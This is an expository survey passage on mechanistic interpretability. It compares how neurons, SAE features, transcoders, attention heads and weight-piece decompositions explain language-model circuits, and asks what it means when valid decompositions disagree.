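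Some features have no counterpart among the neurons. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then checked which text activated them most. That text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for the feature and almost none for the neuron. The neurons were still good detectors by the usual statistical measure, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. If a researcher only checks whether a concept can be detected, two components may therefore appear to have the same role when they don't.

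Matching components by cosine similarity also does not show whether two explanations would group them in the same way. The adjusted Rand index could measure this if both groupings had the same elements, and neuron features could provide them. One could group the neurons by role, group the matching features by role, and compare the results. In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, this would cover only about 9% of the dictionary. These are also the components most likely to be grouped in the same way, so a high score would be little evidence about features such as "red".

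### Does a transcoder copy the computation?

Two explanations of one network can disagree because one of them describes the network badly. To check this for transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians. The Jacobian of an MLP at a particular token is the matrix that tells us how much each output would change after a small change to each input. For a typical transcoder, it is

J = sum over active features of dᵢ eᵢᵀ

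where eᵢ is the feature's encoder vector and dᵢ its decoder vector. Each term is a rank-one matrix that reads one direction and writes another. On any one token, a transcoder therefore has the same form as a parameter decomposition: a sum of rank-one pieces, only a few of which are active.

The pieces of a parameter decomposition must sum to the network's weight matrices, whereas a transcoder's pieces only have to give the right output on the training text. Suppose a neuron depends on the input x₁, and another input, x₂, equals x₁ throughout that text. A transcoder feature that depends on x₂ instead would reproduce the neuron's output perfectly on that text, but changing x₁ alone would change the neuron's output and not the feature's.

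Comparing Jacobians can detect this kind of error. In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone gave about the same value, while the other features together gave about 0.05. For single features, this test favours those that copy neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. That doesn't explain the other features' low similarity as a group, because if they jointly reproduced a substantial part of the MLP's computation, their summed Jacobian should resemble the MLP's however it was divided into terms.

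Another result from Shabalin and Piotrowski suggests that transcoders learn some things the model doesn't use. They kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear map to correct the output. The resulting model matched the original's predictions better than one with transcoders, although it reconstructed the MLP's outputs much less accurately. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because they trained the linear map partly on the model's predictions, while ordinary transcoders learn only from the MLP's outputs.

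Bushnaq and colleagues also compared transcoders with the weight pieces from their own method. As described earlier, their end-to-end transcoders could handle activations either with or without the errors of earlier transcoders, depending on which they had been trained on, but not both. Transcoders trained with only one MLP replaced at a time were the most robust, increasing the loss by 0.13–0.19 when used one at a time and by 0.56–0.99 when all four were used together. If a transcoder had copied its MLP exactly, the condition would make no difference.

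A circuit of transcoder features can therefore pass a test under one condition and still describe a computation that the original model doesn't perform. If it disagrees with a circuit of weight pieces, we can't assume that both are valid. This applies most clearly to end-to-end transcoders, since ordinary transcoders are less able to compensate for each other's errors.

The test also favours weight pieces in one respect. While training them, Bushnaq and colleagues switched off random combinations of pieces in random sets of matrices. As they point out, this covers situations similar to activations with and without earlier errors. Each transcoder was trained under only one of these conditions, so a fairer comparison might include transcoders trained under a mixture. When the training and test conditions matched, the best transcoders also did better than the weight pieces. With 16 active features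 per layer, one increased the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the weight pieces.

The weight pieces are an imperfect copy too. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces needed on each token, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. An explanation in terms of these pieces therefore describes a noticeably worse model, even though all the pieces together sum to the original weights.

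### Large components and small ones

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about how similar two tasks are depending on whether they divide a model into heads and whole MLPs or into neurons, which are much smaller. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched for circuits in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, indirect object identification and science questions. They searched once with heads and whole MLPs as components (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with individual MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model), using the same models, examples and two search methods each time.

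For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of components. The circuit for a task consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of the examples. They then asked how much of each example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, and whether ablating that circuit damaged its own task more than ablating the circuits of other tasks did. The search methods were EAP-IG and RelP:

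| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit in the task's circuit (median), EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| The same, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

A model uses much the same circuit of heads and MLPs for every example of a task, but also for other tasks. When the circuit is described in neurons instead, it is specific to the task but varies a lot between examples.

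These descriptions are compatible. Suppose two tasks use the same ten MLPs but different neurons inside them. Their circuits have a Jaccard overlap of 1 if we count MLPs and 0 if we count neurons, and ablating a whole MLP damages both tasks. The descriptions conflict only if someone concludes from the shared MLPs that the two tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani mention an earlier study of GPT-2 medium in which the circuits for indirect object identification and a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their heads. Researchers took this as a sign of a shared algorithm, but the new results show that circuits can share large components even when their tasks are as different as addition and science questions.

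The low consistency of neurons needs a similar qualification. The top 10% contains at least 23,000 neurons, most of which probably have little effect. If about 4% of them recur, that is still around a thousand neurons. Ablating the recurring neurons hurt performance on the tasks more than ablating random ones did. The verb-form circuits in Llama 3.1 8B contained about 200 neurons, far fewer than any list that Li and Subramani tried. The verb-form sentences also followed fixed templates, so the same neurons were more likely to be useful for all of them.

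The main exception is indirect object identification, where ablating the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy. This is probably because these neuron circuits contain no attention heads, which perform most of the computation in the explanation by Wang and colleagues. Here the smaller components leave out the most important part of the network rather than dividing it more finely.

Li and Subramani's results also show that the search method makes a large difference. For heads and MLPs, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If one researcher used features and EAP-IG and another used heads and RelP, the search method alone could easily explain why their circuits disagreed.

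In a smaller experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with SAE features and got almost the same results as with neurons. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating other tasks' circuits, by an extra 28.3% of the original accuracy with features and 29.7% with neurons. With heads and MLPs, there was no difference. The features recurred only slightly more often across examples than the neurons did. On these two measures, the size of the components mattered more than whether they were learned.

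### One attention behaviour in heads and weight pieces

Small components can be nested inside large ones, since every neuron belongs to one MLP, but attention heads and weight pieces overlap without nesting. Bushnaq and colleagues show this for a simple behaviour, attending to the previous token, in the four-layer language model they decomposed.

The usual explanation would be based on head 1 in layer 1 (the second layer, since the count starts at 0). On average, this head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers call it a previous token head. Other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token, but less strongly.

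The same layer has 15 pieces in use in its query matrix and 48 in its key matrix. A piece reads one direction from the residual stream but can write to all six heads at once. Let bᵢ be the direction that query piece i reads, and aᵢʰ what it writes to head h, and likewise bⱼ and aⱼʰ for key piece j. Apart from a small remainder, the score in head h between a token x and an earlier token x′ is then

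score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of (bᵢ · x) × (aᵢʰ · R aⱼʰ) × (bⱼ · x′)

where R is the rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. Only the middle factor depends on the head. One pair of pieces can therefore direct attention to the same place in several heads.

Query piece 316 and key piece 329 do this for recent tokens. Both are necessary at almost every token (96.7% and 99.8%), and their contribution to the score is strongest at short distances in head 1 and several other heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated query piece 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that normally attends to them. Ablating any other query piece barely changed the average attention pattern.

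| | Explanation with heads | Explanation with weight pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Head 1 | Query piece 316 and key piece 329 |
| Role | Attends mostly to the previous token | Increase attention to recent tokens in several heads |
| What else it does | Attends to earlier punctuation, among other things | Piece 316 also works with key piece 119 to find earlier punctuation |

In both explanations, the attention goes to the same place and the effect is strongest in head 1. They differ on which unit produces the behaviour, so they lead to different predictions. If the first is right, removing head 1 should remove most of the behaviour, along with everything else the head does. The second predicts that the behaviour should survive in other heads, and that eliminating it would require removing the pair of pieces. The ablation of piece 316 supports the second explanation, at least for attention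 patterns.

Neither division refines the other, because head 1 contains contributions from several pairs of pieces and each pair extends over several heads. Key piece 119, for example, is necessary mainly on punctuation, line breaks and some common words. Together with piece 316, it draws attention to such tokens in most heads, but the distance varies. Head 4 seems to attend to tokens many positions back, while head 2 attends only to very recent ones. If we describe only the pieces, we lose this difference between heads.

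Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the directions that the heads involved in this behaviour read from earlier tokens, and found about as much overlap as between random matrices, or slightly less. They take this as weak evidence that the heads attend to the same tokens but carry different information forward. A full explanation would then have to cover both which pieces direct the attention and what information each head transfers.

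For other behaviours, the two decompositions agree more closely. Query piece 308, which is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems", works with a key piece for the word "it". Both the weights and the interaction are concentrated in head 3, with a smaller part in head 5. Someone who studied head 3 alone could have found most of this mechanism and given it the same role.

This example is limited evidence. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how the ablation changed attention, not how it changed the model's performance on a particular task. They also did not compare a circuit of heads with a circuit of weight pieces on the same behaviour. Weight pieces vary considerably with the seed, so another run might divide the same attention pattern among different pieces.

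### Sorting prompts by their circuits

One can also compare two descriptions of a network by whether they treat the same prompts as similar, rather than by their components. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each prompt, so they can group prompts with similar circuits. One can describe each circuit at several levels of detail: only the heads and MLPs, those plus the connections between them, or all of these plus the channel that each connection uses.

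Each head's channels come from the product of its query and key matrices, W_QᵀW_K, which the score between two tokens depends on. The singular value decomposition splits this product into pairs of directions, one for each token. Franco and colleagues call whatever an earlier component writes along one of these directions a signal. They include a signal in the circuit if it is among those whose removal would stop the head from attending where it did.

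Rewriting a head's queries and keys in the way described earlier leaves this product unchanged, so it can't remove the role of one of these channels, though it can remove the role of a single query coordinate. This doesn't show that the model uses the singular directions, but most of the signals that Franco and colleagues found used only one direction, and many had a consistent meaning. By their statistical criterion, short descriptions fit 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

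For indirect object identification, the prompts formed clear groups. The circuits in GPT-2 depended strongly on the order of the two names, while those in Pythia-160M depended more on the wording. The same heads received different signals in different groups, which correspond to different ways of identifying the right name. So a head can be part of the circuit for several prompts but play different roles in them.

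When Franco and colleagues ran the task in four languages, they found that the models reused components across languages but the signals were often specific to one language. Someone who compared an English and a French circuit by their heads might therefore conclude that the model does the same thing in both languages, then conclude that it doesn't after comparing the signals. Grouping the circuits by components would probably put together languages that grouping them by signals would separate. Since one grouping might only subdivide the other, the one-sided indices would be more informative here than the adjusted Rand index.

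Mixing tasks in one dataset can also hide differences between prompts. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately combined addition with recalling which object was in which box, and searched for a single circuit. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes. The circuit for the boxes scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Of its edges, 28% were also in both of the separate circuits, 15% were only in the one for addition and 55% were only in the one for the boxes. A circuit can therefore get a high faithfulness score even when it combines two mechanisms.

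The same thing can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues made several variants of four tasks, for example with different sentence structures or more names, and tested whether a circuit for one variant worked on another. In three models, 43 of 136 pairs worked in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. The circuits in those 7 pairs had a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for the pairs that worked both ways. Each circuit contained 5% of the edges, so random circuits would overlap by only about 0.03. So the circuits that failed to transfer still shared many edges, and overlap alone would hardly have distinguished them from the others.

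For this reason, Rai and colleagues propose first grouping prompts by the estimated importance of each edge, then searching for one circuit per group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, and the resulting circuits showed different patterns of faithfulness. But their grouping also starts from a decomposition into heads and MLPs. If two mechanisms use the same edges but send different signals along them, grouping by edges could miss the difference.

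For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of variants worked in both directions. If one researcher explains this task with attention heads, using sentences with two names, and another explains it with features, using sentences with three, their circuits might differ even if they had used the same components. To attribute the difference to the decomposition, they would have to use the same prompts, and preferably prompts that the model handles in the same way.

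## What does it mean when two valid decompositions disagree?

Suppose two researchers divide the same model into different parts and reach different explanations of the same behaviour, even though they use the same prompts and equally reliable search methods. Before asking which explanation is right, we need to know which criteria each decomposition had to meet to count as valid, and whether the explanations conflict.

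A decomposition is valid if it meets stated criteria, on stated inputs and under stated interventions. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the weight pieces that their four-layer model uses to close a pair of angle brackets around the variables u and v. One search returned 14 pieces. The model still predicted the closing bracket when they switched off all the others, but the circuit failed completely under the most damaging ablation of those others they could find. The circuit is therefore valid for the first kind of intervention but not the second.

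Two explanations disagree if they make claims that cannot both be true. They can use different components without disagreeing. For example, we can explain attention to the previous token in terms of heads or of weight pieces, and these explanations conflict only where they predict different results for removing a head. To find out whether two explanations conflict, we therefore have to turn them into predictions about the network.

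Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend stating three things: the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question; the intervention class, which is the set of changes to the network that the claim is about; and the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish. Their example is refusal. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, the layer carries information about refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they also affect refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism. If two researchers each made that further claim about a different component, their claims would conflict even though their evidence was compatible.

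Two valid decompositions may appear to disagree for several reasons. One may fail under stronger interventions, both may describe the same mechanism in different coordinates, or one may be a more detailed version of the other. The network may also contain redundant mechanisms, or the criteria for validity may not be enough to decide between the decompositions.

### A decomposition that fails a harder test

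Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each training input x has its own component, a made-up set of weights θₓ that gives the same output on x as the full model. Each θₓ counts as necessary only on its own input, and one last component makes them all sum to the original weights. This decomposition reproduces the output on each training input with a single component, but it is only a lookup table, which one could build without studying the network's internals. It would disagree with almost any serious decomposition about almost every mechanism.

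The lookup table fails when one combines its components. Let S₁ be the components that are necessary on input x₁, and S₂ those that are necessary on x₂. Keeping both sets should not change the output on x₁:

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

In the lookup table, the component for x₂ interferes with the output on x₁. The same test matters for combining explanations of single prompts into an explanation of a broader behaviour.

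A robustness test can be too strict. Bushnaq and colleagues point to a toy case in which requiring complete robustness to ablations would exclude a decomposition that seems valid, because a search can find combinations of inactive parts whose small random effects add up. They don't know how much robustness to require, and suggest considering which ablations one would realistically perform and on which inputs. This is sensible, but the same decomposition could then be good enough for understanding one prompt and not for editing the model.

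### Different coordinates and different scales

If two explanations describe one mechanism in different coordinates, we should be able to use either one to predict the effect of intervening on the other's parts. In the two-number network from earlier, setting u to zero changes h₁ to (h₁ − h₂)/2. Someone who knows only that h₁ carries the output can therefore predict that the output will be zero when the inputs are equal and stay correct when they differ, which is what happens. Conversely, setting h₁ to zero makes u and v cancel, so someone using basis B would correctly predict an output of zero.

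New inputs can then show which parts of an explanation only reflected how the network was described. On the input (3, 1), u contributes 2 and v contributes 1 to the output of 3. Basis B's formula still gives the correct output, but its description of two separate routes no longer holds.

The explanations must make different predictions about the new inputs. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method that learns from such changes cannot separate the two, so one researcher could call a component "positive sentiment" and another "holiday reviews", and these texts would not show either label to be wrong. To test the labels, they would need a text such as a negative holiday review, which has the topic without the positive sentiment.

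Real decompositions are harder to translate because SAEs leave reconstruction errors and some features have no counterpart in the other decomposition. If a translated explanation predicts only 70% of an intervention's effect, the missing 30% could come from a conflict between the explanations or from a poor translation. If each explanation also predicts only about 70% of the effect of interventions on its own components, the missing 30% is weak evidence of a conflict.

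In refinement, the two decompositions differ in scale, as when a larger SAE splits one feature into several. To test whether their explanations agree, one can ablate all the fine components together and check whether the effect matches that of ablating the coarse one.

But nested components can still have conflicting roles. Suppose a coarse component slightly raises the score of "Mary", and a finer decomposition splits it into one part that raises the score a lot and a second that lowers it almost as much. Ablating both parts together would have exactly the same effect as ablating the coarse component. Yet the role "promotes Mary" would be wrong for the second part, because removing that part makes "Mary" more likely. To find such conflicts, one also has to ablate the fine components separately.

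### One mechanism or two?

When two circuits can each produce a behaviour, the network may contain redundant mechanisms. Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment on a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements and is active in both hemispheres before a movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, activity did not recover before the movement was due. The two sides therefore seem to be partly redundant, and the connection between them allows one to restore the other.

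In a neural network, one can remove the circuit from explanation A, the circuit from explanation B, and then both. In the simplest cases, the behaviour should respond as follows:

| | Without A's circuit | Without B's circuit | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism described twice | fails | fails | fails |
| Two redundant mechanisms | survives | survives | fails |
| The model relies only on A's circuit | fails | survives | fails |

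The result in the first row would also occur if A and B were successive steps of one mechanism, so each circuit's location in the network matters.

The rest of the network can react to the removal, which makes the results harder to interpret. In GPT-2 small, backup heads compensate for missing name movers, which could make a single important circuit look redundant. Removal can also make a part look more important than it is. Hu and colleagues mention that silencing one brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts singing, although birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. They attribute the immediate effect to disruption of the areas downstream. Zero ablation can similarly do damage just by giving later layers unusual activations, as it seemed to in the capital-city task.

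If the mechanisms are redundant, both researchers may be right that their circuit is sufficient, as with the disjoint sets of neurons that could each flip a model's answer. They are wrong only if they also claim that nothing else in the network could do the same.

### When the criteria leave the matter open

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post about choosing between circuits, shows in a toy network that additional criteria can narrow the choice without settling it. Two scores measure the effect of swapping a circuit's activations between a normal run and an altered one, and several circuits scored perfectly on both. Two more scores measure the effect of swapping all the activations outside the circuit instead. A single set of nodes scored best on these, but several ways of connecting those nodes tied.

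This reading can't be tested directly, because a tie shows only that the tests so far have not distinguished the two decompositions. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, a new kind of intervention could separate two decompositions that pass every current test.

### The argument that there is no single correct explanation

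Some people draw a stronger conclusion from such ties. Their argument can be put like this:

1. Both decompositions satisfy the criteria for a good explanation.
2. The roles they assign are incompatible.
3. No further legitimate criterion decides between them.
4. Therefore, there is no single correct explanation.

One objection to premise 1 is that the criteria may be too easy to satisfy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem can be serious for causal abstraction, a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this account as a common language for interpretability.

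The researcher starts with an algorithm that has an intermediate value, such as whether the names in a sentence follow the pattern "A and B … A" or "A and B … B". An alignment map φ rewrites a layer's activations h as a new list of variables, φ(h), some of which are supposed to hold that value. To test this, the researcher swaps those variables between two inputs, as Méloux and colleagues did with neurons. The map has to be invertible so that φ⁻¹ can turn the changed variables back into activations for the rest of the network.

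The variables are neurons if φ leaves the activations unchanged, and directions in activation space if φ is a rotation. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that in every layer some activations lead to each possible output. The network must also have enough neurons to match the steps of the algorithm, and the set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text.

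Roughly, this works because each input produces distinct activations, so φ can assign it whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can turn the result into activations that lead to the required output. The map is a lookup table, much like the decomposition with one component per input.

Trained maps came close to this in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested them on Pythia models, using a task that requires choosing the right name. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm based on name patterns matched the network's output 100% of the time, even in models with random weights. Such models cannot do the task, so the map must have supplied what they lacked. With linear maps, the match in a 410-million-parameter model improved during training, roughly in step with the model's performance.

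Findings about where a network represents a value can also disappear when the map is more flexible. In a small MLP that compares pairs of vectors, certain intermediate values seemed hard to find in the third layer using linear maps, but nonlinear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer.

The nonlinear maps still worked on new sentences with familiar names, which is the kind of held-out test researchers usually report. The problem appeared only when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data, which made the match poor.

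These results are a strong reason to restrict how an explanation may relate to a network, but they don't establish which restriction is right. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps if there is reason to believe the network represents the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may do part of the task themselves.

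The same concern applies to any learned function used to produce an explanation of a network. In parameter decomposition, that function estimates which pieces are necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues note that they could easily get almost perfect outputs using only the selected pieces if they trained for this directly, but that this would not show that the pieces capture more of the model's computation.

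A defender of premise 1 can reply that strict maps don't guarantee uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues used only sets of neurons, which is about as strict as a map can be, and still found many explanations of their XOR networks. So the premise can be true for reasonable criteria, at least in small networks.

### Are the roles really incompatible?

Premise 2 is harder to defend together with premise 1. If two explanations predict different results for some intervention, we can perform it, and at least one explanation will have predicted the wrong result. If they predict the same result for every intervention, it is unclear what they disagree about. Either way, we don't have two equally good explanations that conflict.

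The two explanations of attention to the previous token, one using heads and the other using weight pieces, are an example of the first possibility. They led to different predictions, and an ablation supported the one using weight pieces. The two-number network is an example of the second possibility, since an explanation in either basis correctly predicts the effects of interventions in the other.

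The best reply is that some claims may conflict even though no *relevant* intervention can distinguish them. In the XOR networks, the swaps only used activations that real inputs produce. Setting a neuron to a value between those might show that it behaves like one logic gate rather than another. But none of the network's four inputs produces such a value, so the result may not tell us anything about how the network computes XOR. If we exclude such interventions, two researchers could assign different gates to the same neuron and never be proved wrong.

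This reply works best for networks with few inputs. A language model has an enormous range of activations, so two explanations could differ on many more relevant interventions. None of the comparisons between heads, neurons, features and weight pieces described so far shows a pair of roles that stayed incompatible after translation and further tests, but usually nobody has tried to translate them.

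### Could another criterion decide?

Consistency is one candidate for a further criterion. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that a method should find the same features every time it runs, apart from differences in order and scale. Their reasons are largely practical. If features change between runs, researchers can't easily reproduce a circuit and have to label the features again. If the training data is private, outsiders also have little reason to trust features that appeared in only one run.

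They consider the goal realistic. On Pythia-160M, features from different runs of TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 after one-to-one matching. The average was 0.51 for the rarest group of features and 0.96 for the most common. Pairs with similar directions also received similar automatic explanations. However, the 0.80 is a favourable figure because they chose the settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE.

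Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect a unique answer. Suppose no two different lists of at most k active features ever produce the same vector. The three features at 120 degrees from earlier violate this condition for k = 2, because f₁ + f₂ = −f₃. If two dictionaries satisfy the condition and both reconstruct a suitable dataset exactly with k active features, they must contain the same features. For a dictionary of n features, the theorem uses a dataset of this size:

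k × (number of ways to choose k of the n features)²

With 16 features and three active at a time, the theorem requires about 941,000 vectors. In a simulation with the same settings, TopK SAEs recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97 from 50,000 vectors, so the requirement is stricter than necessary. But with 16,384 features and, for example, 32 active, the theorem would require about 10²⁰⁰ vectors. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct their inputs exactly, so the theorem can't explain the result on Pythia.

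We can use consistency to rule out decompositions that depend on chance, but not to choose between two that are both stable. A model's attention heads are fixed, so if TopK features were also perfectly reproducible but led to a different explanation, we would need another way to choose.

Inconsistency also doesn't prove that there is no correct answer. In another simulation, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data built from 80 true ones. The learned features matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, so the SAEs largely found the single correct dictionary, but two runs matched each other with an average similarity of only 0.77. The gap arises partly because the first figure counts just the best 80 matches, while the second includes all 160 features.

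Song and colleagues want a measured level of stability before anyone makes claims about causes or safety. Some researchers object that features only need to be useful, and that a focus on stability would hold back exploration. Song and colleagues agree that a single run is fine for exploring. Other researchers would rather study circuits than worry about individual features, but Song and colleagues answer that circuits are suspect if their features change from run to run. This is a fair concern about a particular circuit, but as the neutrino model showed, a role can persist even when the feature that fills it changes.

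Bushnaq and colleagues give consistency less weight because they suspect that a network has a whole space of equally good decompositions. They point out that neural networks learn well partly because many different solutions exist. This is only indirect support, since it concerns how many networks can solve a task, not how many ways there are to describe one trained network. Goodfire, the company behind the weight-piece method, sounds more confident in its explainer, which describes pieces that meet the criteria as real computational structure. The two views are compatible if a network can have more than one real decomposition.

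There may also be fewer valid decompositions of a narrow behaviour than of a whole model. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the weights that process selected inputs and collect everything else in one large component. They report that this gives reproducible circuits in small language models. If that holds up, two runs of the method might agree about how a model closes brackets even if they disagree about the rest of the model.

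Simplicity is another possible criterion, but it depends on what is being simplified. SAEs are meant to give a short description of the activations, and parameter decompositions a short description of the weights in use. Bushnaq and colleagues would ultimately like a short description of the computation itself, including its nonlinear steps, but they say that nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a component's computation is. Such a measure would allow SAE features and weight pieces to be compared on equal terms, whereas now each method can count as simpler by its own standard.

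Joshi and colleagues and Hu and colleagues suggest changes to how researchers argue about decompositions, but do not say which one to choose. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state their assumptions, so that any claim of uniqueness comes with the conditions under which it holds. Hu and colleagues propose treating the choice of parts as a hypothesis. If a single neuron seems to explain a behaviour, researchers should check whether the wider population still carries the computation without it, and if a population seems to explain it, whether a few neurons would be enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly recommends presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition instead of the true features.

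Premise 3 is therefore unproven. Researchers haven't agreed on a criterion for choosing between decompositions, but several candidates remain open, and some could favour one decomposition. Even if all three premises were true, there might be several correct explanations, as Bushnaq and colleagues suspect, or only one, which we couldn't identify from the available evidence.

### Which claims survive a change of components?

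When two decompositions disagree, the result of a specific intervention still holds, as long as one describes the change itself. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a single weight piece that is active at the start of emoticons. They replaced its output direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o", and the model then predicted surprised faces. The edit changes the same numbers in a weight matrix whether one thinks in terms of weight pieces, neurons or features, so any rival explanation has to be compatible with the result.

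Five other pieces in the same matrix are also active at the start of emoticons, so the success of the edit does not show that this piece alone handles emoticons. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the example because it looked easy. A conventional fine-tuning method with 947 training examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

The claim that a network computes an intermediate quantity and uses it can also survive disagreement between decompositions. In "The athlete that the managers like", the quantity could be whether the main subject is singular. To support the claim, we should be able to read the subject's number off the activations with a suitably restricted map, and changing that number to plural in the activations should change the verb from "does" to "do". The map has to be restricted because an unrestricted one can find almost anything, as Sutter and colleagues showed. Hu and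 colleagues stress the second test because networks often contain information that they don't use for the task.

Neither part mentions a particular kind of component, so researchers can test the claim with neurons, SAE features or weight pieces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds the requirement that the effect match the concept. If an intervention meant to change only the subject's number also changed the tense, it would have affected something else. Passing the tests in two independently found decompositions is better evidence than passing them in one, although both decompositions could share an assumption such as linearity.

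When two valid decompositions disagree, we usually have to drop the claim that one component alone produces a behaviour, because "alone" is relative to a list of components and each decomposition has a different list. A single SAE feature may correspond to several neurons, or one head to parts of several weight pieces. Hu and colleagues mention a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read task information from the population after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for it. Someone who recorded only those selective neurons could easily have concluded that they alone carried the information.

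Such claims can fail even within one decomposition. In the circuit for closing angle brackets, removing one of two important pieces lowered the probability of the right token from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. It is safer to say that the model keeps track of which kind of bracket is open and uses this to choose the closing one than to say that either piece closes the bracket. In this decomposition, at least two pieces contribute to the choice. The description of what the model does can be tested with other components, but how many of them contribute would have to be worked out again.
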